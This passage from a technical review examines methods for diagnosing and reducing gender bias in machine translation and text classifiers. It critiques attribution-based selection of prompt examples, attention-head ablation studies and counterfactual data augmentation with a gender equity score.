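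The published figures don't establish the direction of the effect, but the raw scores could. The code repository of Attanasio and colleagues lists the scores of both models in both languages among its released data, so one could recompute the averages and see which translations have the lower ones.

Some other results support the text. For the sentences with "they", Attanasio and colleagues report the pronoun's median score separately for masculine and feminine translations. In Spanish, Flan-T5's median was 0.089 when it wrote a masculine form and 0.159 when it wrote a feminine one. The medians for mT0 were 0.201 and 0.357. Both models also had a higher feminine median in German. If the same holds for sentences with "she", the pronoun would score lower when the models wrongly translate a woman as a man than when they translate her correctly. However, feminine forms made up only 4% to 11%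 of the translations of these 240 sentences, so each feminine median is based on roughly 10 to 26 cases.

If the text is right, a low score helps to find misgendered women, but only modestly. A difference of 14% is small compared with the difference between groups. In Flan-T5's German translations, for example, the score for men in male-dominated jobs is 44% lower than for women in female-dominated jobs. Someone who picked the lowest scores regardless of group could easily end up with correctly translated men.

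Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the pronoun gets a higher score whenever the model writes a feminine form, whatever the reason. The pronoun would then score higher for correctly translated women than for misgendered women, and lower for correctly translated men than for misgendered men. The figure for men in female-dominated jobs fits this, since on the text's reading the pronoun counted 5% more when the models got them wrong. If this explanation is right, the score partly reflects which form the model wrote, which readers can see in the translation without computing gradients.

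If the caption is right, the case for choosing examples with low scores is much weaker. The pronoun would have had more influence on the translations that misgendered women, which would suggest that the model took the pronoun into account but still chose the wrong gender, rather than ignoring it. Choosing the examples with the lowest scores would tend to select sentences about women that the model already translated correctly. Low scores might still identify sentences in which the model relied on its default, such as those about male mechanics, but they would no longer identify its errors. Any benefit from the resulting demonstrations would need another explanation.

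### Comparing a form with its alternative

One problem is that Attanasio and colleagues' score concerns the choice of "mecánico" over every other word, when the question is why the model chose it over "mecánica". Contrastive explanations address this by attributing the difference between two outputs. The function F becomes the score of the masculine form minus the score of the feminine form, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. The attribution score for "mechanic" then measures only how much the word shifts the translation toward the masculine or feminine form, not how much it makes the translation about a mechanic.

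Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, applied the idea to 60 natural English sentences that leave one person's gender open. They translated the sentences into German with OPUS-MT and wrote a version of each translation with the opposite gender. They compared the two versions at the first word where they differed, such as "der" and "die". This avoids scoring the noun after the article has already settled the gender.

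One sentence describes a scotch maker who finds a way to engage with "a consumer who might otherwise just toss that bottle away". The words that contributed most to the gender the model assigned to the consumer were "scotch", with 0.079 of the total attribution, and "maker", with 0.075. Across the sentences, 31% of the influential words were nouns and 29% were verbs, and most were grammatically close to the word for the person.

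Hackenbuchner and colleagues compared these words with the ones that 20 people had marked in each sentence as affecting their impression of the person's gender. In 49 of the 60 sentences, at least one person had marked the word with the highest attribution. The best of their other selection rules reached an overlap of 83.3%, which fell to 68.3% when they counted only words marked by at least two people.

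These overlaps may be high partly because 20 people free to mark anything will mark many words between them, and the study gives no figure for words picked at random. People and the model also drew different conclusions. OPUS-MT used masculine forms in 88.3% of the sentences, while most annotators imagined a woman in a third of them. Agreement with people makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output. Hackenbuchner and colleagues say they don't claim faithfulness.

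The study's sentences have no pronoun that settles the gender, so the study can't show whether a low score for "she" means the model didn't use the pronoun. It does offer a way to look for what makes a model default to one gender. If "scotch" leads the model to make a consumer masculine, someone could choose examples in which whisky drinkers are women. A search for gender errors would never suggest those examples, because neither gender is wrong.

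### Switching off attention heads

A stronger test of whether a model uses the pronoun is to interfere with the model and see whether the translation changes. Manna and colleagues did this in their November 2026 study with TowerInstruct, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. They ranked each model's attention heads by how much weight the heads gave to the pronoun while the model was writing the occupation and its article. They then set the output of the highest-ranked heads to zero, adding one head at a time up to 20.

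At each stage, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as "el" and "la". They used Italian, French and Spanish but not German, where an article like "der" can be masculine or feminine depending on its grammatical case. All the sentences came from minimal pairs that the model had translated correctly, and they kept only cases where the intact model gave the right article the higher probability. A flip means the wrong article became more probable than the right one after they switched off the heads.

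| Model and target language | Heads switched off | Flips for women | Flips for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| TowerInstruct, French | 5 of 1,024 | 79.1% | 4.3% |
| TowerInstruct, Spanish | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2, Italian | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| GemmaX2, French | 17 of 672 | 51.9% | 8.1% |
| GemmaX2, Spanish | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
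| TowerPlus, Italian | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| TowerPlus, French | 16 of 672 | 27.8% | 1.4% |
| TowerPlus, Spanish | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Switching off less than 3% of the heads changed many references to women into references to men, while most references to men stayed masculine. In TowerInstruct, switching off four heads changed about three quarters of the references to women in the Italian sentences. As a control, Manna and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads, up to 20, and the probabilities hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that the flips came from general damage to the model. They plot the control results as curves without giving flip rates, so one can't subtract a control rate from the percentages above. They also chose the number of heads for each row after seeing where the curves began to level off.

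A masculine default would explain the imbalance. Models that default to "el mecánico" need information from "she" to write "la mecánica", but they can write "el mecánico" without any from "he". This would also explain why Flan-T5 and mT0 can have high accuracy for men in male-dominated jobs despite low attribution scores.

Stereotypes also influence some models. In GemmaX2, 67% to 71% of women in male-dominated jobs flipped, depending on the language, compared with 24% to 31% of women in female-dominated jobs. Among men, 13% to 19% of those in female-dominated jobs flipped, but almost none in male-dominated jobs did, so the model does sometimes rely on "he" for a male nurse. In TowerPlus, the two groups of women flipped at similar rates.

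This is good evidence that losing the cue can cause a model to misgender women, as the first premise requires. It does not prove that ordinary errors happen this way, because Manna and colleagues started with correct translations and introduced errors. When the intact model makes an error, the pronoun could still have affected its computation but been outweighed by other information. TowerPlus also kept the right article for most women without its top-ranked heads, so gender information must reach its output by other routes. Nobody has repeated the experiment on Flan-T5 or mT0, which have a different architecture.

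### Why causal tests carry more weight

Attention weights and attribution scores can both differ from the pronoun's actual effect on the translation. An attention weight describes how much one head draws on a word, but other parts of the model may not use what that head passes on, or the information may travel through other words first. Attribution has the advantage of covering the whole computation from input to output, but it depends on the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, and how one combines sub-words and dimensions. Neither method involves changing the pronoun's influence and observing the effect on the translation. Switching off heads does, and switching off random heads shows the effect of a similar disturbance elsewhere in the model.

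The simplest causal test is to swap "he" and "she" and translate again, which needs no access to the model's internals. If the swap has no effect, the test can't show whether the model made no use of the pronoun or other cues outweighed it.

Swapping the pronoun would still be a better check on the attribution scores than comparing them with whether the translation was correct, as Attanasio and colleagues did. A translation can be correct even if the pronoun had no effect on it. If a low score means that the pronoun made no difference, the occupation should keep the same form after the swap more often in low-scoring sentences than in high-scoring ones. WinoMT already contains both versions of most of its sentences, so this test could use the released scores without computing new attributions.

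## Choosing prompt examples by low attribution

Attanasio and colleagues (2023) tested whether a corrected example of an overlooked pronoun teaches a model more than a random example does, using Flan-T5 and mT0, which newer models have since superseded. With four low-attribution examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 made fewer gender errors in Spanish than with four random ones. But the two prompts also differed in how they translated the second person mentioned in each example. When that person's gender is random in both prompts, Flan-T5 no longer does better with the low-attribution examples.

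### From scores to a prompt

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the WinoMT sentences by how much the pronoun contributed to the translated occupation, and keep the lowest as a pool.
2. Sample four sentences from the pool, spread across men and women and across stereotypical and counter-stereotypical jobs.
3. Have people translate the four sentences correctly.
4. Put the four translated sentences at the start of every prompt.

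Attanasio and colleagues translated the sentences themselves, since one of them is a native speaker of Spanish and German. They don't give the size of the pool, although it determines how strict the selection is. Four sentences from the lowest 20 would all have extreme scores, while four from the lowest 1,000 might hardly differ from a random sample.

With four examples and four groups, each prompt presumably contains one sentence from each group. Only two of the examples are then counter-stereotypical, a woman in a male-dominated job and a man in a female-dominated one. Another shows a man in a male-dominated job, a case Flan-T5 already gets right 95% of the time in Spanish. There is a good reason to include every group, though, because men in male-dominated jobs have the lowest average scores in German, and a simple ranking could fill the prompt with them.

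However, spreading the selected examples across the four groups also makes them more like the random ones, which Attanasio and colleagues balanced in the same way. In Spanish, Flan-T5 misgenders about 60% of women in male-dominated jobs, so it will probably get a random sentence from that group wrong. Based on its accuracy in the four groups, a random balanced prompt has about a 77% chance of containing at least one sentence the model gets wrong, so the experiment compares two fairly similar prompts.

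Each demonstration has a question marked "Q:" and an answer marked "A:". The question consists of the word "Translate", the English sentence and "to Spanish?", and the answer is the human translation. For the mechanic sentence, the question would be "Translate The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery. to Spanish?" The answer could be "La mecánica le dio un regalo a la empleada porque ganó la lotería."

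This answer makes the clerk a woman, but "al empleado" would be equally correct. Attanasio and colleagues therefore tried three versions of the low-scoring prompts, translating the other person in every example as a woman, as a man, or with a gender chosen at random.

### The published result

The main comparison uses Flan-T5:

| Target language | Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
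| Spanish | None | 65.1% | 7.2 | 35.1 |
| Spanish | Four random | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 |
| Spanish | Four with low scores | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 |
| German | None | 67.5% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| German | Four random | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| German | Four with low scores | 69.8% | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, all three measures improved with low-scoring examples. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points and ΔS fell by 15.5, but random examples alone raised accuracy by 3.8 points and lowered ΔS by 12.9. Any balanced set of translated examples shows the model that Spanish has feminine forms for these jobs and that the pronoun determines which form to use. Only the remaining 3.3 points of accuracy and 2.6 points of ΔS support choosing examples by attribution score.

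The German result is mixed. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but ΔS moved from −1.2 to −10.4, so the model now did noticeably better on counter-stereotypical sentences than on stereotypical ones. Attanasio and colleagues suggest that the earlier ΔS may have been artificially small because accuracy was lower. Low accuracy can have that effect, as it does in a system that always uses masculine forms, but a 2.3-point gain in accuracy seems too small to explain a change of 9.2 in ΔS.

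In German, the random examples left accuracy almost unchanged but raised ΔS to 24.4, so the model began to favour stereotypes it had barely followed before. Four examples can evidently change which people a model misgenders with little effect on how many.

The scores for prompts without examples are inconsistent within the paper. For Flan-T5 in Spanish, accuracy is 65.1% in the main comparison and 65.6% in the appendix. Using the appendix figure would reduce the gain from 7.1 points to 6.6. In German, accuracy is 66.9% in one place and 67.5% in another. These differences hardly matter, but mT0's Spanish ΔS is 42.7 in one table and 33.8 in another. Attanasio and colleagues don't explain the discrepancies.

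### The other person's gender

For the low-scoring examples, the main comparison uses whichever of the three versions did best: the feminine version in Spanish and the masculine one in German. For the random examples, it uses only the version in which the other person's gender was also random. The full results in the appendix allow a fairer comparison. These are the accuracy scores, with the other person's gender in brackets:

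| Model and target language | No examples | Random examples (random) | Low scores (random) | Low scores (masculine) | Low scores (feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 65.6% | 68.9% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Flan-T5, German | 67.5% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| mT0, Spanish | 51.9% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 58.2% | 60.8% |

When the other person's gender is random in both sets of examples, Flan-T5 scores 68.7% in Spanish with low-attribution examples and 68.9% with random ones. In German, it scores 64.5% with low-attribution examples, which is lower than with random examples (67.4%) or no examples at all. The published advantage for Flan-T5 therefore depends on comparing the best of three prompts with a single prompt of another kind.

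The feminine version also puts more feminine forms in the prompt. The four examples contain eight occupations, and two of the four pronouns refer to women, so translating the other four people as women makes six of the eight occupations feminine. In the random version, four would be feminine on average. Flan-T5 tends to use masculine forms in Spanish, and the extra feminine forms might counteract that regardless of the pronoun scores. Nobody has reported how well randomly chosen examples do when the other person is always translated as a woman.

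This explanation doesn't fit all the results. If the number of feminine forms alone mattered, the random version should usually fall between the masculine and feminine ones, but it has the lowest accuracy of the three in both languages for Flan-T5. Perhaps the model does better when the examples treat the other person consistently, or perhaps the differences are mostly luck. Also, with four random choices, the chance of exactly two women and two men is only three in eight, so the two prompts with random genders may have contained different numbers of feminine forms.

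Two results still favour the low-scoring examples. In German, with the other person's gender random in both sets, the low-scoring examples left a much smaller gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences than the random ones did (ΔS of −7.4 versus 24.4), although overall accuracy was lower. ΔG was similar in size but opposite in sign, at −6.8 for the low-scoring examples and 5.5 for the random ones.

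The other favourable result comes from mT0 in Spanish. All three low-scoring prompts beat the random one by more than 11 points, and the version with random genders beat it by 14. Choosing the best version can't explain a gap that large. But the random prompt also did worse than no prompt examples, which suggests that something went wrong with it. ΔG fell from 29.7 to 25.1 and ΔS from 33.8 to 11.7 even as accuracy dropped. mT0 may have produced more translations in which the scoring program could not find a gender, which count as errors. Attanasio and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A second set of random examples would show whether mT0 handles random examples badly in general or only this set.

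The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few human-translated examples can reduce gender errors, at least for Flan-T5 in Spanish. It gives little evidence that low pronoun scores identify better examples for that model. They might for mT0, but the evidence is a comparison with one poor prompt.

### The significance test and the luck of the draw

Attanasio and colleagues report that low-scoring examples did significantly better than random ones on accuracy (p ≤ 0.01 in Spanish and p ≤ 0.05 in German) and on F1 (p ≤ 0.01 in both languages). They used a bootstrap test, drawing 1,000 samples of about 1,170 test sentences each (30% of the total) and checking whether one prompt still did better than the other. They report no such test for ΔG or ΔS.

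The test shows that the result would probably hold for the same two prompts on a different sample of similar sentences. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because many WinoMT sentences are near copies of each other, and a bootstrap that draws them separately overstates how much independent evidence they provide.

To conclude that low-scoring sentences make better examples, we need to know how much accuracy varies between prompts chosen by the same rule. Attanasio and colleagues report only one set of random examples for each model and language, and their three low-scoring versions apparently use the same English sentences and differ only in the other person's gender. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen with another four low-scoring sentences or another four random ones. Even so, accuracy across the three low-scoring versions ranges from 68.7% to 72.2% in Spanish and from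 64.5% to 69.8% in German. Both ranges are wider than the published advantage over random examples, 3.3 points in Spanish and 2.4 in German.

Taking the best of three prompts also produces an advantage by chance. Suppose the low-scoring prompts were no better than random ones, and accuracy varied normally between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly the spread among the three German versions. The best of three would then score on average 2.5 points above a typical prompt. That alone could account for the advantage in German and most of the advantage in Spanish. The bootstrap does not correct for this, because Attanasio and colleagues chose the best version using the same test set.

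The paper's description of the test is also slightly inconsistent. The appendix refers to examples chosen by how much the English occupation contributed to its translation, while the rest of the paper uses the pronoun's contribution. This is probably a slip, but it concerns the comparison that the significance claim is based on.

### Demonstrations from the test set

The four demonstrations come from WinoMT, which is also used to measure the improvement. Attanasio and colleagues don't mention removing the demonstrations before scoring. Copying four answers would raise accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the overlap matters little in itself.

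The larger problem is that WinoMT's stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences reuse the same 40 occupations. Each is the scored occupation in about 79 sentences. Four demonstrations name up to eight occupations and translate each correctly. If all eight are different, the prompt provides vocabulary for roughly a fifth of those sentences.

One example suggests that this affected the translations. For a sentence in which a carpenter makes a desk for a female clerk, Flan-T5 first wrote "el secretario", which is masculine and means "secretary". With the demonstrations, it wrote "la empleada". Attanasio and colleagues think the better word came from a demonstration that contained "clerk". If the clerk was the other person in that demonstration, the feminine version would have used "empleada", so the model might have copied the gender along with the word.

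Random examples also provide vocabulary, but for different occupations. A set that happens to include words the model often gets wrong could therefore perform better for reasons unrelated to pronoun scores. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose demonstrations with occupations that don't appear in the test. *DR.GAP* (2025) reduces bias with a single demonstration containing a reasoning trace, and uses a separate development set to choose that demonstration.

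### Which translations changed

Attanasio and colleagues found 348 corrections in Flan-T5's Spanish translations, 235 in counter-stereotypical sentences and 80 in stereotypical ones (the other 33 presumably came from sentences that are neither). They describe this as a higher success rate for counter-stereotypical sentences, but these also had more errors to correct. Based on the accuracy of the four groups, Flan-T5 originally made an estimated 638 errors in counter-stereotypical sentences and 227 in stereotypical ones. By this estimate, the demonstrations helped about equally with both, correcting about 37% of the counter-stereotypical errors and 35% of the stereotypical ones.

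The demonstrations also seem to have caused new errors. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points, a net gain of about 276 of the 3,888 sentences. If 348 sentences went from wrong to right, about 70 others must have gone from right to wrong.

The gap between men and women also grew for some occupations. These are the occupations for which Attanasio and colleagues report the largest changes in ΔG, here on a scale where 1 equals 100 points:

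| Occupation | ΔG without examples | ΔG with low-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appraiser | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Therapist | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Sheriff | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Designer | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Editor | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Farmer | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Veterinarian, teenager, resident and advisor (each) | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The improvements are smaller than the deteriorations. The gap for editors is among the five that shrank most, yet it shrank by only about 0.03, while the gap for farmers grew by about 0.31. Overall ΔG could still fall from 7.2 to 2.1 because a gap that favours men in one job can cancel out a gap that favours women in another. Results for single occupations may be unreliable, since four of them have exactly the same two scores, which suggests that each score comes from only a handful of sentences.

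The published translations suggest that Flan-T5 learned something more specific than using feminine forms everywhere. It changed "la enfermera" to "el enfermero" for a male nurse and "el bibliotecario" to "la bibliotecaria" for a female librarian. The other person remained masculine in all four translations that Attanasio and colleagues chose to show, although the best Spanish prompt always made that person a woman. But four selected sentences can't establish a general pattern. WinoMT accuracy doesn't measure how the other person is translated, and nobody measured whether the demonstrations changed the model's prior bias.

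### Failed translations and missing quality scores

The method failed for mT0 in German. When the prompt contained demonstrations, the output was almost always empty or in another language, so Attanasio and colleagues give no scores for it. Without demonstrations, mT0 matched Flan-T5's COMET score of 0.75 when translating European Parliament debates into German, so a good score without demonstrations doesn't guarantee that a model can use them.

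None of the general quality tests used demonstrations, so they don't show whether the gain in gender accuracy made other parts of the translation worse. WinoMT wouldn't show this either, because it checks only the gender of one occupation. In one of the four published examples, the correct word for carpenter, "carpintero", becomes the misspelled "carpentero", though this may be a typing error in the paper. In another, the verb in "she charged a thousand dollars" becomes "cobrara", a subjunctive form that doesn't fit the sentence. The earlier translation, "cobraron", was also wrong because it is plural. Both new translations count as successes because the gender of the occupation is right.

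Attanasio and colleagues could easily have scored the quality of these outputs, because they had already scored translations of the parliamentary debates with a version of COMET that needs no reference translations. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, used a reference-free version to score translations of WinoBias sentences. Scoring translations of the same WinoMT sentences produced with and without demonstrations would show whether quality fell sharply, though it would not catch every mistake.

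### No replication on newer models

No study appears to have repeated the experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026. Reproducing it exactly would be hard because Attanasio and colleagues list the four translated demonstrations as work in progress in their code repository instead of providing them.

Several later studies use parts of the method, but not to select demonstrations. Hackenbuchner and colleagues cite the 2023 experiment and use attribution to explain a model's choice of gender. They point out that earlier work set no threshold for the score at which a word counts as influential. Choosing low-scoring examples raises the same problem, since there is no agreed score below which a pronoun counts as overlooked. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) applies integrated gradients to Llama 3 and Mistral models to find and alter neurons associated with bias.

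The closest recent comparison of selection rules is *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), which tests randomly chosen examples against sets with equal numbers of men and women, among other rules. Its models process images as well as text, and it doesn't use pronoun scores. In translation, Manna and colleagues gave their models no demonstrations in March 2026 because they wanted to study the models' behaviour without optimising the prompt. Their November study did the same. The organisers of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (GITT, 2026) noted a trend towards using interpretability tools against gender bias, but none of the titles in the proceedings suggests a replication.

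The old results may not transfer to newer translation models. TowerPlus already follows the pronoun in most Spanish minimal pairs, so it has far fewer errors for demonstrations to correct than Flan-T5 did. Its remaining errors may also have different causes. But a newer model might make better use of demonstrations.

### How to isolate the effect of low scores

A better experiment would vary the selection rule and keep everything else the same, including the balance between groups, the translators, the order of the examples and the other person's gender. It would need at least four rules:

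| Rule for choosing examples | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Lowest pronoun scores | Whether the proposed method works |
| Random | Whether any translated examples would do as well |
| Highest pronoun scores | Whether the direction of the score matters |
| Random among misgendered sentences | Whether the score adds anything to a simple check for errors |

If low attribution scores identify the most instructive sentences, the highest-scoring sentences should do worse than random ones as prompt examples. If the lowest- and highest-scoring sentences both do better than random ones, extreme scores may just pick out unusual sentences. The comparison with misgendered sentences matters in practice because anyone can find errors from the translations alone, while attribution is slower and requires the model's weights.

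Attanasio and colleagues' design has one set of four examples per rule, but comparing the rules reliably would take many sets. If accuracy varies between sets with a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 35 sets per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level. That would take at most 140 translated sentences per rule, and fewer if some sentences appeared in several sets.

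The researchers would also have to keep the occupations in the demonstrations out of the test and run every rule with the other person as a man and as a woman. If they wanted to single out a best version, they would have to choose it on separate development sentences before testing it. Besides accuracy, they could report minimal pair accuracy to show whether the model follows the pronoun, prior bias to show whether the examples changed its default, and the share of translations with no detectable gender. A reference-free quality score on the same outputs would show whether the rest of the translation got worse.

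## Counterfactual data augmentation and choosing which counterfactuals to keep

A training set can hold thousands of examples, far more than a prompt, and a program can produce them by swapping the gendered words in existing sentences. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named this method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. CDA uses no diagnostic signal, because the program swaps words in every sentence it can. Later methods use a model's outputs to choose which of the swapped sentences, called counterfactuals, to keep. Most of the experiments concern English text classifiers, such as toxicity detectors, so their results may not apply to translation.

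### Copying or replacing the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies the training text, swaps the gendered words in the copy and trains the model on both versions. The simplest version uses a list of 124 word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". For example, it copies the sentence "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery" and changes "she" to "he". Researchers use the same kind of minimal pair to test translation systems. If a text has 96 sentences about male mechanics and 4 about female ones, the augmented text has 100 of each.

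Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object that duplication produces text with odd statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, and the vocabulary is too small for a text of that length. They propose counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the gendered words with a probability of one half and keeps only the resulting version. The 100 mechanics would become about 50 men and 50 women, and the training set would stay the same size. The program decides once per document, not per sentence, so that nobody changes gender halfway through a text.

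### Swaps that fail

The word "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", so the program has to work out the grammatical role of each "her". For example, "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him". A sample word list in *FairLangProc*, a paper on a software package for reducing bias (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), contains a similar mistake. It pairs "his" with "hers", which would turn "his car" into "hers car".

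Other failures come from ambiguous words, gaps in the list, names, and sentences whose meaning depends on gender. The first two examples below are from *FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024), and the other two are from *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022).

| Original | Swapped copy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" | "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" | The words have a second, gendered meaning |
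| "Laura discovered her passion for programming after teaching herself" | "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself" | The list lacks "herself" |
| "Kate you stupid woman!" | "Kareem you stupid man!" | The new name may also suggest a different ethnicity |
| "women drivers are terrible" | "men drivers are terrible" | The copy no longer repeats the stereotype |

The last case is a problem for a sexism detector because Zayed and colleagues give each copy the same label as its original. The two sentences aren't equivalent, though one could argue that both are sexist.

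A more careful version from Lu and colleagues doesn't swap gendered words that refer to a named person, so that Elizabeth isn't called "he". But as Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out, a text that calls Tom "a successful and powerful executive" is then copied unchanged, and the training data contains "he" with "executive" twice as many times. They therefore swap names too, using 2,500 pairs drawn from US social security records. The two names in a pair are about equally common and equally specific to one gender. Pairing John with Taylor would often leave the person male, since Taylor is also a man's name, and if the rare name Sybil replaced every James, "Sybil" would become associated with masculine contexts.

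### Benefits and costs

CDA is popular largely because it is simple, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021). It needs no access to the model, and nobody has to decide which occupations are stereotypical. Lu and colleagues found that CDA reduced bias while preserving accuracy. Without it, bias grew during training because the models learned to use gender to make better predictions.

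The survey also lists two drawbacks: good word lists take a lot of work to compile, and the training data doubles in size. Much of the added data may be useless. One of Zayed and colleagues' datasets has 16,907 tweets but only 1,617 pronouns such as "he" and "her", so at least 90% of the tweets contain none. Some of those contain a name or a word like "women", but CDA copies the rest unchanged. Translation data takes more work, since a swapped English sentence also needs a new Spanish one, with "el mecánico" instead of "la mecánica".

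### The gender equity score

Zayed and colleagues rank counterfactuals by how much the swap changes the model's output. Their gender equity (GE) score is

GE(s) = ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖₂.

Here s is a sentence and s′ is its gender-swapped copy. The function f gives the model's logits, which are its scores for each label before it converts them into probabilities. The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm.

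Suppose a classifier gives a comment a logit of 1.2 for "toxic" and −0.4 for "not toxic", and gives the swapped copy 0.9 and −0.2. The differences are 0.3 and −0.2, so the score is √(0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.36. The swap lowers the model's estimated probability that the comment is toxic from 83% to 75%. Zayed and colleagues report the same score for the language model BERT when "okay king of the Wikipedia Nazis" becomes "okay queen of the Wikipedia Nazis". The comment about Kate scores 0.11. A sentence without gendered words always scores 0, because its copy is identical.

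A high score suggests that the model associates the gendered words with one of the labels. Training the model on both versions with the same label should weaken that association. A small flaw is that the score can be high even when the prediction hasn't changed. For example, raising both logits by 0.3 leaves the probabilities unchanged but gives a score of 0.42.

For translation, the score would have to be reversed. The Spanish word for the mechanic should change when "she" becomes "he", so a small change is a bad sign.

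### Training on fewer examples

Zayed and colleagues tested the score on BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that they trained as classifiers on three datasets. One contains tweets labelled as sexist or not. The other two contain comments labelled as toxic or not, with 159,686 from Wikipedia's discussion pages and 125,000 from a collection called Jigsaw. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, which vary the starting point of training.

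They measured fairness mainly by demographic parity on template sentences. It equals 1 minus the difference between the shares of sentences the model flags before and after the gender swap. A model that flags 30% before and 24% after has a parity of 0.94. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one.

In the first experiment, they trained on all the originals and added a growing share of the counterfactuals, starting with the highest-ranked. Parity generally rose faster with the GE ranking than with a random order or with rankings by three scores for how much an example matters to accuracy. EL2N measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, GraNd measures how strongly the example would change the model's parameters, and the forget score counts how often the model gets the example wrong after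 having got it right. But for RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments, EL2N and GraNd did almost exactly as well as GE, and their selections overlapped more with GE's than on the other datasets. A developer who already computes these two scores might therefore gain little from GE on some data.

The gains in parity often came with a loss of AUC, so the second experiment looked for a compromise:

1. Keep a random 30%, 40% or 50% of the originals.
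2. Add between 0% and 50% of the counterfactuals, choosing those with the highest GE scores.
3. Train on each of the 18 possible mixes, and pick the one with the best parity among those that lose no more than 3% of AUC.

This recipe gave fairer results than full CDA or substitution for both models and all three datasets. Of the rankings Zayed and colleagues tried, the reverse one, which added the lowest-scoring counterfactuals, gave the least fair results. The recipe's best mixes contained 20% to 45% as many examples as full CDA. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, the best mix was 30% of the originals and 10% of the counterfactuals.

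Two of the paper's main claims follow partly from the design. The method uses at most half as many examples as CDA because no mix could be larger than that, and it loses at most 3% of AUC because the rule excluded any mix that lost more. The recipe's result was also picked from 18 attempts, while CDA and substitution had one each, so some of its lead over them may be luck. The comparison with the reversed ranking is fairer because that also had 18 attempts. Trying all the mixes takes nearly six times as much training as a single run of full CDA, so the smaller dataset saves time only for someone who already knows a good mix.

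It is also unclear whether the score does much more than find sentences with gendered words. Sentences without any score 0 and go to the bottom of the ranking, whereas a random selection of tweets may consist largely of unchanged copies. Zayed and colleagues didn't test the right control, a random selection from only the sentences that contain gendered words. Random selection from all the sentences already did fairly well compared with CDA. A ranking that, according to the paper, keeps the lowest-scoring originals as well as the lowest-scoring counterfactuals also did fairly well. It may have worked because it removed the originals from which the model would have learned the association.

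The ranking is fairly stable. With BERT, the top 10% of examples chosen using each seed overlapped by more than 60% with those chosen using the average of all five seeds. Random selections would overlap by about 10%. The 60% figure is slightly inflated because each seed contributes to the average it is compared with. Zayed and colleagues computed the scores after one pass through the training data, and computing them after up to five passes changed less than 20% of the selection when they kept 30% or more of the examples.

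### Does the GE score count as interpretability?

Zayed and colleagues call their approach behavioural because it compares a model's outputs without examining anything inside the model. The GE score is not an interpretability method if interpretability means explaining how a model computes its output. It also can't identify which word affected the output. In "Kate you stupid woman!", the program replaces "Kate" with "Kareem" and "woman" with "man" at the same time, so a change in the output might be due more to the name than to the noun.

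In a broader sense, any measurement of how part of the input affects the output is an explanation. By that standard, the GE score is arguably better than the attribution scores that Attanasio and colleagues used, because it is a causal test. But computing it requires a program that can swap the words correctly, whereas an attribution method can score "she" even in sentences that would be garbled by swapping words from a list.

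### Why counterfactual data works, and when it doesn't

The main theoretical dispute is about counterfactuals that people write by editing a text just enough to change its correct label, for example by turning a negative film review into a positive one, rather than by swapping words from a list. Gender swaps in a toxicity dataset are meant to keep the label the same. In translation, however, changing "she" to "he" changes the correct translation, so the dispute is more relevant there than to the experiments with the GE score.

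*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur et al., 2020) discusses classifiers that had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romance" of a positive one. When someone edits a negative review of a horror film to make it positive, they have no reason to remove the word "horror". The word then occurs with both labels, so the classifier can no longer use it as a shortcut.

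They explain this with a simple linear model. Two features of a text have a common cause, but only the first affects the label. A classifier that measures the first feature perfectly gives the second no weight, but if the measurement is noisy, it uses the second as a partial substitute. With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, the weights on the two features are 1 and 0 without noise, and 0.6 and 0.2 with it. Editing the first feature while leaving the second unchanged breaks the correlation between them, so the second no longer helps predict the label. By analogy, a translation model that doesn't reliably detect "she" would rely partly on the stereotype of a mechanic, and training it on pairs that differ only in the pronoun would remove that reliance.

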